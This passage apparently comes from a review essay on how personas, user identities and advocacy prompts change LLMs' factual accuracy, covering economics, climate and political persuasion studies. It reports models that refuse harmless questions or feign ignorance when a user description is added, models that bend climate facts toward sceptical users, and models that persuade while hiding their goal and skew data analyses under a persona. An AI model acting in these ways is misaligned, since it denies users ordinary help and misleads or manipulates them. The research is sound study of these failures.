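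A false finding can have the same effect. In another test, the researchers misreported the related study's result without warning the models. They tried three wrong labels for each study, and in 49% of cases a model's answer changed depending on which label it saw. Giving models more room to think lowered accuracy on this test by 9.7 points on average. An operator may therefore change an assistant's answers more by supplying selected or misreported studies than by supplying an example of the preferred outlook.

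Stronger steering might still have a large effect on answers to these questions. Four political examples shifted the larger models considerably in Bianchi and colleagues' tests, and five economics answers shifted GPT-4.1 nearly as far as fine-tuning did. But those examples stated views on policy, while each of Lee and colleagues' examples reported one finding. Testing the same model on the 878 items with a free-market persona, an interventionist persona and no persona would directly measure how much a stance reduces accuracy.

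### A contrary result from economists' opinions

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared 15 unsteered models with panels of leading economists and found that the models leaned in the other direction. The models rated 885 propositions that the economists had voted on, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and gave a short reason for each rating. Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the economists' most common answer most often (64.6% of the time) and Grok 4.1 least often (45.2%). The models matched that answer less often when the economists disagreed with each other.

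The researchers then compared each model's stated reason with five sample arguments, one for each possible vote, to estimate how strongly the model agreed or disagreed. On this measure, 13 of the 15 models were closer to the market-oriented "freshwater" economists associated with Chicago than to economists who favour more intervention. This held after accounting for the content of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sample arguments and was one of the models tested, so its style could have influenced the scores.

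This doesn't contradict the EconCausal result, because agreeing with an economist's opinion is different from predicting what a study found. Many of the panel's propositions mix facts and values. A model could also reason like a Chicago economist in general terms and still misjudge a particular study of hospital regulation. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) measured preferences about outcomes instead, by varying several features of economic policies to see which ones affected the models' evaluations. The models put a high priority on employment, which the study classes as a left-wing lean, but a model can have that preference and still report the evidence accurately. A single label such as "left-leaning" therefore can't describe how a model handles economics.

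### Steered models that analyse the data themselves

Steering has also changed the factual conclusions a model reaches when it uses software tools to analyse a dataset rather than recalling an existing finding. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 survey data from many countries and asked whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. The system prompt included a short paragraph of pro-immigration belief in half of the runs and anti-immigration belief in the other half. Both prompts also asked for rigorous analysis using the model's best statistical judgement, without asking for a particular result.

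In each run, the language model fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then picked one to report. The pro-immigration runs tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while the anti-immigration runs tended to report that it lowers support. On average, the two groups' estimates of the effect of a one-percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support. Human research teams with opposed views on immigration differed by 2.8 points when they analyzed the same data.

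According to the logs, the two personas got nearly identical results in the first round. In one anti-immigration run, the model then treated a negative association in a simple analysis as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. In a pro-immigration run with an essentially identical result, the model wrote that differences between countries might be distorting it and chose to adjust for them. Each step is defensible, but the gap between the personas' estimates widened over the ten rounds, and widened again when the model chose which analysis to report.

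The researchers also ran the test on data in which they had randomly shuffled immigration levels, removing any true relationship with welfare attitudes. The personas still reached opposed conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points, less than half the gap on the real data. Because the correct answer was known to be zero, this is direct evidence that a stance can create a factual error.

Most of these errors would be hard to catch. A separate AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 analyses across four research questions, and the results above include only analyses that passed. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields assessed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The reviewers often disagreed, and they read summaries instead of rerunning the code, so they saw about as much as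 a reader of a published paper would. Each analysis cost about $1.68 and took roughly 15 minutes, so anyone who wanted a particular answer could afford to try many times.

Other datasets give similar results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) assigned personas to AI analysts while holding the data and the hypothesis fixed. The share of runs in which the analyst concluded that the hypothesis was supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the personas at the two extremes, depending on the dataset. Removing runs that failed a compliance check narrowed the difference but didn't eliminate it.

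Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no accuracy gap on the EconCausal items, yet a one-paragraph belief made it report opposed estimates from the same data. A model's evenness without steering is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy with a persona, at least when it can choose its own analysis. Miao and colleagues propose running many AI analyses of the same question and checking how extreme the reported estimate is compared with the rest. A newspaper could do this before publishing its assistant's estimate of a tariff's effect on jobs. If only 2% of plausible analyses gave an estimate at least that extreme, an editor would have reason to doubt it, even if the analysis had no obvious mistake.

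## Partisan personas, truthfulness training and judgements of fact

In Miao and colleagues' experiment, a paragraph of political belief changed the estimates a model drew from the same data. Other researchers have studied whether political identities also change a model's judgements when it has no data to analyse. Conversely, training a model to prefer true statements can shift its politics.

### Partisan personas and persuasive messages

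Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, told six small open models to act as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. The models rated how likely they were to endorse a message, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The messages were 7,730 tweets from the start of the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of each set used slogans, name-calling, loaded language, or appeals to fear or prejudice. The estimated average ratings were:

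| Messages | Typical user | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without a persuasion technique | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| Tweets with one | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 |
| News without a persuasion technique | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| News with one | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 |

The left-leaning and right-leaning personas gave almost the same ratings to plain tweets, but the right-leaning persona rated persuasive ones a full point higher. This doesn't establish that a right-leaning persona makes a model more gullible, because the analysis doesn't take account of which side a message favours. If most of the persuasive tweets expressed views that the models associate with the right, the right-leaning persona may have endorsed them for their content, and a different set of tweets could reverse the result. In the news passages, that persona's extra endorsement was largest on topics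 such as border security, immigration arrests and censorship on Facebook, which fits this explanation.

Endorsing a message also differs from judging it to be true, since a message's tone doesn't determine its accuracy. The study therefore shows that a persona changes which messages a model endorses, but not that it changes which claims the model judges to be true.

Personas also affect judgements about hate speech, which mix fact and value. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), two larger models, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, became more sensitive to hate speech against the left when given left-wing personas, and against the right when given right-wing ones. In smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B, the persona mainly changed how much hate speech the model detected overall.

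### Motivated reasoning without a persona

People often interpret evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Models might have picked up this habit from human text, and if so, a suitable cue could trigger it even without a persona. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving ten models the materials from four published experiments. In one, people read about a 2007 energy law and where the parties stood on it. Those who expected that they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. The other experiments covered subjects such as fracking, oil drilling, immigration and tax cuts.

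The models didn't reproduce the human pattern. The researchers calculated 22 rank correlations, each comparing one model's average answers with people's across the conditions of one experiment. Only three were above 0.32, and the highest was 0.53. The models also declined to answer so often that only three of the ten gave enough responses in all four experiments.

This doesn't show that the models weighed the evidence fairly, because a cue about party loyalty may have no effect on a model that has no party to defend. The models' opinions also correlated less strongly with their own ratings of the arguments than people's did. In the two experiments that measured this, the correlation was 0.79 and 0.90 for people and between 0.19 and 0.77 for the models.

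Pate and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which models with personas did pursue different motives. They tried demographic personas on one of the four experiments, with some of the models, and still didn't find the pattern seen in humans. But Miao and colleagues' belief paragraphs produced something very like motivated reasoning. Whether a persona has this effect seems to depend on its content and the task.

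### When the user claims an identity

A persona specifies whom a model should speak as, while a user's claimed identity only indicates who is asking and so gives the model no reason to change a fact. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* found that a persona in the system prompt moved a model's baseline stance on policy but had little effect on how far the user's identity or opinion then shifted that stance.

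In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested factual answers by adding a one-line description of the user to questions from five datasets, which covered trivia, biomedical research, advanced science, statements about tables, and short factual questions. The descriptions weren't partisan. Some fitted the question, such as a researcher in the relevant field, and others were picked at random from a large collection.

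Random descriptions significantly lowered all six models' accuracy on the biomedical questions. Claude Sonnet 3 fell from 40.2% to 18.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 45.1% to 41.8%. A fitting description raised Claude Sonnet 3 to 47.6%. On trivia, a random description cut Claude Sonnet 3's accuracy from 87.6% to 60.0% but barely affected the newer Claude Sonnet 3.5 or DeepSeek-R1.

Many of the failures were refusals. When a self-described safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, a model declined to help with illegal activities. The researchers examined 2,000 cases in which adding a random description changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something it had answered without the description. A quiz can reasonably count refusals as wrong answers, but they contain no false claims, so the drop in accuracy overstates how much false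 information the models gave.

These results come from tests in which a system prompt told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant, which reduced the effect of the descriptions but did not eliminate it. On the short factual questions, a random description changed Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy by 22% of its original value without this instruction and by 0.3% with it. For Claude Sonnet 3, the change was 89% without the instruction and 58% with it.

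The instruction worked less well when the description was about the user's attitude to evidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered 31.5% of the short questions correctly with no description, 16.0% when the user was described as sceptical and 14.5% when the user was described as credulous. Describing the user as a conspiracy theorist had little effect (30.1%).

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran a more political test. Scripted users revealed their views on climate change over several messages, asked a question about it, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two LLM judges scored the answers from 0 to 10, where 10 means agreement with the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans.

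Four of the six systems, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2, gave nearly the same answers about climate change to everyone. Their average scores for strongly sceptical users and for users who strongly accepted the evidence differed by less than 0.2 points. All four moved toward the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they could adapt to the user but didn't on climate change. Gemma 4 31B took a position in only 52% and 58% of its answers to the two groups of sceptics, compared with at least 96% of its answers to everyone else.

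Grok 4.3's answers averaged 6.8 for strong sceptics, 8.4 for users who strongly accepted the evidence and 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing. Agreement with the user can't fully explain this pattern, because even users who accepted the evidence got answers further from the consensus than users who had revealed nothing. Most of Grok's answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down its severity. About a quarter called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated, which were the clearest factual errors in the test.

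Timoneda argues that a developer has less to lose by letting a system answer firmly when the evidence is strong. If so, the results for climate change may not apply to the employment effects of a minimum wage, where the evidence is disputed.

A model may also infer a user's identity from earlier conversation. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) asked Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B yes-or-no factual questions on politically charged topics after showing them real conversations. The answers were more likely to fit a conservative outlook after an older person's conversation and a liberal one after a younger person's. The study measured whether answers were consistent between users, not whether they were correct. The conversations also differed in both subject and style, so it is hard to know which caused the change.

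### Telling role-play from error

A model that makes a false claim while playing a role may be simulating a real partisan correctly. A model playing a protectionist might say that the 2018–19 tariffs revived American manufacturing employment, and one playing a free-trader might say that trade with China hurt no American workers.

Whether such a claim counts as an error depends on the task. Antelmi and colleagues asked models to respond as partisan social media users, so endorsing a false message could be the right answer. Miao and colleagues asked for rigorous analysis, so the task doesn't justify the models' opposing estimates.

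A simulation can also be wrong about the people it represents. If few protectionists believe that the tariffs revived manufacturing, a model that always says so when playing a protectionist caricatures them. Checking this requires answers from real protectionists, because an expert answer key only shows whether the belief is true.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a role changes what a model internally represents as true. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B historical personas, such as Charles Darwin, and chose false statements that each figure would probably have believed. For Darwin, one such statement was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous ether. They then used a linear probe on the model's activations to place each statement on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and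 the average true one is 1.

Prompting alone changed the models' output but had little effect on this measure. Even after the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 300 in-character answers, the false period beliefs moved only 0.05 toward the true end. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the fine-tuned model defended these beliefs 14% of the time. The rate was 65% for true statements that the historical figure would also have accepted, so the model wasn't giving way to every challenge.

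More thorough training had a larger effect. Open Character Training, which uses a written account of a character's outlook and further examples of the model reflecting in character, moved Llama's false period beliefs 0.12 toward the true end and raised the defence rate to 62%. A deeply trained stance may therefore become harder to separate from the model's other factual answers.

The study didn't include modern partisans, and the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. The study is still good evidence that a model can assert something in a role without treating it as true elsewhere, but it doesn't show that this holds for every political persona.

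A simpler test works without access to activations. The tester asks a factual question once without a persona and once in the role. The tester then tells the model to leave the role and report what the evidence shows. For a question with a settled answer, the results suggest different explanations:

| Without a persona | In the role | After leaving the role | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
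| Right | Wrong | Right | Role-play |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The persona's effect has persisted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model gets the fact wrong anyway |

The test should run each question several times and include both market-oriented and intervention-oriented personas. It identifies the source of a false claim, but the claim can still do harm. Someone who reads only the protectionist persona's answer about tariffs comes away with a false belief, even if the model would have corrected it when asked.

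### Training for truth

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a separate model that scores answers so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained only to prefer true statements would also prefer one political side.

They started with three sizes of Pythia, an open model, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained copies of each on four datasets, which covered common misconceptions and other difficult questions, claims from Wikipedia, school-style science, and obvious facts and falsehoods. Each training item paired a true answer or statement with a false one. If $r_{\text{true}}$ and $r_{\text{false}}$ are the model's scores for the two, the usual loss for this kind of training is

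$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{true}} - r_{\text{false}})}\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 when a true and a false statement score equally, and 0.13 when the true statement scores two points higher. Training therefore pushes the scores of true and false statements apart.

To measure political lean, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, with similar style and length. They defined lean as the difference between the average scores of the left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. Larger models usually leaned further left.

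Three existing reward models trained on human preferences also leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further left. But they also differed in training data and method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The lean varied a good deal by topic. Each figure below is the sum of the topic's coefficient and the baseline coefficient in the researchers' regression. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The reward scales differ, so only numbers within the same column are comparable.

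| Topic | Trained on truth | Trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.232 | −0.669 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 | −0.860 |
| Climate change | −0.066 | −1.371 |
| Minimum wage | −0.014 | −0.599 |
| Taxation | +0.031 | +0.125 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 | −0.483 |

The political lean of the models trained on truth therefore varied by economic topic. They leaned left on unions and slightly right on taxes, and were close to even on the minimum wage.

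### Why the truth-trained models leaned left

Fulay and colleagues found very little political material in the training data that could have caused the lean. It made up about 2% of the dataset on misconceptions and less than 1% of the others. Before training the models, they removed the political examples they found, but the lean still appeared.

Style is another possible explanation. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model could learn to penalise the word. The researchers tested this with a much simpler model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the obvious facts and falsehoods, so style may explain the result for that dataset, but it didn't show the same pattern on the other three. But this model can't detect broader features of style, such as a measured tone across a whole sentence.

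The test statements may also be uneven, because GPT-3.5 wrote them for both sides and could have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual. Fulay and colleagues audited the statements for quality and relevance, but acknowledge that GPT-3.5's biases could have affected them.

Another possible explanation is that the left-leaning statements contained more true claims, or that accurate text and left-leaning text tend to appear together in Pythia's pretraining data. If true claims were the main cause, climate change should show one of the largest leans, because the scientific evidence strongly favours one side's factual claims. But in the truth-trained models, the lean on climate change was much smaller than the lean on labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values. This is evidence against true claims being the main cause, although it doesn't rule out a looser association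 between factual writing and the left.

A useful control would be to train the same models to prefer the false statements. If they then leaned right, the difference between truth and falsehood would explain the lean. If they still leaned left, the cause would more likely be the original model or the test statements. This control is more important because Kamal and colleagues found that even non-political fine-tuning changes political scores. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training for truth produces a stronger lean than training for other goals.

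There doesn't seem to be a direct replication. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave language models Germany's Wahl-O-Mat quiz and found a similar pattern, in which larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties. But they measured the opinions of finished models and didn't train any to be truthful, so their result can't show that truthfulness causes the lean.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes a much stronger claim in its title. The paper cites the many studies that have found a left-leaning bias, but a bias can be common without being inevitable. When Siu and colleagues steered models against hallucination, one moved left and another moved right. In Lee and colleagues' economics tests, several newer models were more accurate than their predecessors and more even between the market-oriented and intervention-oriented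 sides.

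## Factual errors when a model argues one side

Advocacy is the strongest form of a stated stance because the operator tells the model to persuade someone of a position as well as hold it. Two large studies published in December 2025 checked the accuracy of claims that models made while advocating. One found that accuracy fell when models used more factual claims to persuade. The other found more errors in arguments for right-leaning election candidates than for left-leaning ones.

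### Counting and scoring claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 participants in the UK talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The set of positions was politically balanced. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns with a model that argued for it. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group, most of whom had chatted with a model about a non-political topic, such as dogs or office work.

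Every persuasion prompt told the model to persuade the user of the position without revealing that goal. Seven of the eight prompts also gave a method, such as telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values, while the eighth only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. The "information prompt" asked for facts and evidence, including specific studies and information that the user was unlikely to know.

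The models made 466,769 checkable claims, far too many to check by hand. GPT-4o therefore listed the claims in each message, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). A score above 50 counted as accurate. If conversation $j$ contains $n_j$ claims, of which $a_j$ are accurate, a model's accuracy over $J$ conversations is

$$A = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{a_j}{n_j}$$

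Conversations without any checkable claims don't count.

Suppose an intervention-oriented model writes that the federal minimum wage has been $7.25 since 2009, that the Congressional Budget Office expected a $15 minimum to lift 900,000 people out of poverty, and that no study has ever found job losses from raising the minimum wage. The first two claims are true and the third is false, so its accuracy is two thirds. A market-oriented model cites the same forecast's estimate of 1.4 million lost jobs, which is accurate, and adds that every study finds losses, which is false, so its accuracy is one half. The method scores only the claims in a model's output, so neither model is marked down for omitting the figure the other cited.

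To validate the method, two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages. Their average ratings correlated closely with the automated ones, at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, but all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o. The automated checker could also be too lenient throughout, or slightly harsher on one political side, and still correlate highly with the human ratings.

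### Accuracy by model and by prompt

Across the experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate. In the first experiment, accuracy ranged from 40% for the tiny Qwen 1.5 0.5B to 85% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Among models the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were more accurate, but size predicted accuracy poorly among commercial models. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 scored 70%, while the much older GPT-3.5 scored 83%.

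The scores are easiest to compare within one experiment, since GPT-4.5 went from 70% in the second to 81% in the third. These are the results from the third, where the first number in each cell is for the seven other prompts combined and the second is for the information prompt:

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims (%) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90 → 84 | 8.5 → 10.4 |
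| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82 → 72 | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78 → 62 | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73 → 45 | 9.0 → 11.8 |

With the information prompt, all four models made roughly three times as many claims, persuaded people more and became less accurate. The drop in accuracy ranged from 5 points for the older GPT-4o to 28 points for Grok-3.

Multiplying the number of claims by their accuracy gives a rough estimate of how many of the extra claims were accurate. It is rough because the accuracy figures are averaged over conversations rather than claims. The March 2025 GPT-4o went from about seven accurate and two inaccurate claims per conversation to about 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate. A little over half of the additional claims were accurate, compared with 78% of its claims under the other prompts. The same calculation gives about 82% for the older GPT-4o's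 additional claims and 28% for Grok-3's.

So the people who talked to an information-prompted model heard more true facts as well as more false ones. Average accuracy may have fallen because a model can state only a limited number of facts reliably on any subject, and any further claims are less reliable. But the prompt also asked for information that the user was unlikely to know, and obscure facts are probably harder to get right even in small numbers. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

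### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models for persuasion in two ways, with opposite effects on accuracy.

Researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. This made two Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

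In the second experiment, they fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first. Accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points, and persuasiveness didn't change significantly. A likely reason for the gain in accuracy is that GPT-4o, which was more accurate than Llama, had produced most of the conversations they chose from. Training on persuasive text therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate if the text is accurate.

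The largest change came from OpenAI's own training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and 12.5 percentage points less accurate. OpenAI doesn't publish what it changed between the two, so we can't tell from this comparison whether greater persuasiveness caused the drop in accuracy.

Hackenburg and colleagues then used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on their combination of language model, prompt and training. These shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% inaccurate, across all conversations.

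### Whether the false claims do the persuading

An operator would have a reason to want falsehoods if they made a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. The model was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt (the estimate was 0.7 points lower, which was not statistically significant). However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to reveal much about the effect of lying. Comparing all the experimental conditions gives better evidence. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. The false claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims.

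A later series of experiments supports the link between the number of claims and persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders such as champion debaters. The models were 4.1 points more persuasive even after the debaters had practised against them. When the researchers limited the models to replies of human length and speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and the advantage disappeared. Because length and speed changed too, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

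Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Telling a model to use many facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information prompt in two experiments with 19,145 Americans, on raising the federal minimum wage to $15 and on in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, models argued against whatever view the participant held. On the minimum wage, the information prompt raised the share of people taking the model's side by 14.0 percentage points, and a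 plain request to persuade raised it by 13.7. Across both issues, GPT-5 was much less persuasive with the information prompt (11.0 points) than with the plain request (20.4 points), as its predecessor GPT-4.1 had been in the first experiment.

Chen, Kalla and Le also had a language model rate the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Heavier use of sources and numbers was not associated with how much people's views changed. Urging people to do something, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association, although a model may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already seems convinced. On this evidence, an operator can't assume that having a model cite many statistics, which risks making it less accurate, will make it more persuasive.

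### The cost of taking a side

These results don't measure how much accuracy a model loses just by arguing for one side, because there is no neutral baseline. Hackenburg and colleagues checked only the political conversations, in which every model was trying to persuade. The control conversations were about other subjects, so they couldn't have served as a baseline even if someone had checked them. The seven other prompts also asked for persuasion, so the drops in the table show only how much less accurate models were with one way of persuading than with seven others.

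The figures do set an upper limit on how much accuracy a model lost by taking a side, because a neutral model can't be more than 100% accurate. The August 2024 GPT-4o was 90% accurate while arguing under the other prompts, so taking a side can have lowered its accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points on this measure. For Grok-3 the limit is 27 points, which is too high to be of much use.

As with the economics questions, a direct test would compare the same model with and without a stance. The stance prompt would have two versions, one that only tells the model to argue for a higher minimum wage and one that adds the information prompt. The researchers would repeat both with the model arguing against the increase, keep the answers to a similar length, and hide the prompts from the fact-checkers. They could then measure how much accuracy the model loses when it goes from neutral answers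 to plain advocacy, and how much more it loses when the added prompt makes it try harder to persuade.

### Candidates of the left and the right

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the other December 2025 study, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They told the models to be respectful and stick to facts. The American conversations moved support for a candidate by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that effect remained a month later.

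Lin and colleagues then fact-checked thousands of the models' statements. Most were accurate. But even though the models had instructions to be factual, their claims for right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate than their claims for left-leaning ones, in all three countries and across models.

Vargiu and Nai attribute the difference to imbalances in what the models "know". Models may have seen fewer accurate arguments for right-leaning candidates in their training text, or learned them less well. This is plausible, since most of the unsteered models in the economics tests were also less accurate on one side's questions. If this is the whole explanation, giving both advocates equally good briefing notes should eliminate the difference.

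The models may instead have reproduced the campaigns' own arguments. If one candidate's speeches contained more false claims, a model arguing as that candidate's supporters do would repeat more of them. Scoring a sample of each campaign's speeches with the same method would show whether the speeches had the same gap. Such a gap would reflect those campaigns rather than conservative or progressive positions in general.

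The three national elections also involved only a handful of candidates. Trump alone is unlikely to explain a pattern that appeared in all three countries, but it could still come from the particular people who were running. Comparing liberal and conservative positions on the same subjects, using a set like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used, would remove the candidates from the comparison.

Finally, the fact-checking could be uneven. Suppose the advocates on each side make 100 claims, 80 of them true, and an automated checker catches all the false ones. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of the left's true claims and 15% of the right's, measured accuracy will be 76% for the left and 68% for the right. This could happen if the checker shares the default lean of most models, or if its web searches favour sources sympathetic to one side. As with LLM judges of stance, agreement between several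 checkers wouldn't rule out this problem. A better check is to have equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning people score the same claims, and compare their scores with the checker's separately for each side's claims.

People who talked to the pro-Trump model heard more false statements if the models or the campaigns were the source of the errors, but not if the checker was. In either case, the result is a weak guide to economic advocacy, where the two sides often make similar errors in opposite directions.

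### Results with newer models

The models in both studies are now old, and at least one newer model has done much better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had GPT-5.6 Terra argue with 1,500 adults in the UK about 60 of Hackenburg and colleagues' positions. They used the same information prompt and procedure for extracting and scoring claims. Of 12,681 claims, 95.7% scored above the cut-off of 50 and counted as accurate. Of the 545 that failed, 284 scored exactly 50, so only about 2% of all claims scored below the cut-off. Accuracy ranged from 83.5% on the worst issue to 99.3% on the best.

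Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that newer models may supply more information without the same loss of accuracy. They point out that GPT-5.6 made 2.0 claims per message, nearly three times the average of 0.7 in the earlier study. But the 0.7 average covers all eight prompts and many small models. With the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation, while GPT-5.6 made between eight and nine in conversations of at most six turns. Some of the gain in accuracy could therefore come from making fewer claims.

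The August 2024 GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because it made about 11 claims per conversation with this prompt, only slightly more than GPT-5.6. It was 84% accurate, so GPT-5.6's 96% is a real improvement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. They chose issues on which the earlier models had been especially persuasive, and their checker searched the web as it was in August 2026.

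The result also lowers the upper limit on how much accuracy a model loses by arguing one side. Since 96% of GPT-5.6's claims were accurate, arguing a case could have reduced its accuracy by at most about four percentage points, even with a prompt that had made older models much less accurate.

Other recent models may not do as well. Of the six that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested, some were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. An operator would have to test the model it plans to use.

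### Reducing errors while keeping the side

Lin and colleagues' results show that telling a model to be truthful, the easiest remedy, isn't enough. Asking for citations isn't enough either, since models became less accurate when the information prompt instructed them to cite specific studies. A model can make up a study as easily as a statistic, so a citation helps only if a person or a program opens the source and compares it with the claim.

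The benefit of web search depends on what the model finds. When Grok chose candidates in the US midterm races, its searches often returned the sites of campaign groups. The free-trade *Harbour Courier* could avoid this by giving its assistant a file of approved evidence on tariffs, with the date and source of each figure, and telling it to use only those figures. If the file contained only findings that support free trade, the editorial could still be misleading even if every claim in it were accurate.

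A checking step would apply the researchers' scoring method to a draft before anyone reads it. One model writes the argument, another lists its claims and checks them, and the software removes or corrects those that fail. Suppose a draft has 28 claims, 17 of them accurate, as in the March 2025 GPT-4o's conversations. If the checker removes nine of the 11 false claims and two accurate ones, 15 of the remaining 17 claims are accurate, and accuracy rises from 61% to 88%.

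The shorter text might persuade fewer people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so removing 11 claims could reduce persuasion by around three points. That figure is an association across prompts, and may not hold when the missing claims are mostly false.

Bias in the checker also matters more here than in a study, because it changes what people read. A checker that wrongly rejects more of the protectionist side's true claims would leave a protectionist newspaper with a weaker case than the evidence allows. Before relying on a checker, an operator can test whether it rejects true statements that favour each side equally often. Two such statements are that Chinese import competition did lasting damage and that the 2018–19 tariffs brought no job gains.

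Choosing a different model may do more than any of this. With the same prompt, accuracy ranged from 62% to 96% across the two GPT-4o versions and GPT-5.6. Operators of open models can also fine-tune on accurate examples of advocacy, which made Llama more accurate without making it less persuasive.

Operators can also limit the influence of the errors that remain by telling readers what the model is doing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some participants a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Those participants' opinions moved by 6.3 points, versus 12.6 points without the card. A label saying only "AI-generated" made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. Since almost all of this chatbot's claims were accurate, the card must have reduced the influence of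 true claims as well as false ones.

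## Loss of balance without false statements

An assistant can give a lopsided picture of the evidence on tariffs without making any false claims. The imbalance can come from which findings it selects, the order it presents them in, the words it uses and the sources it relies on. Checking each claim for accuracy will not detect this.

### Two accurate answers about tariffs

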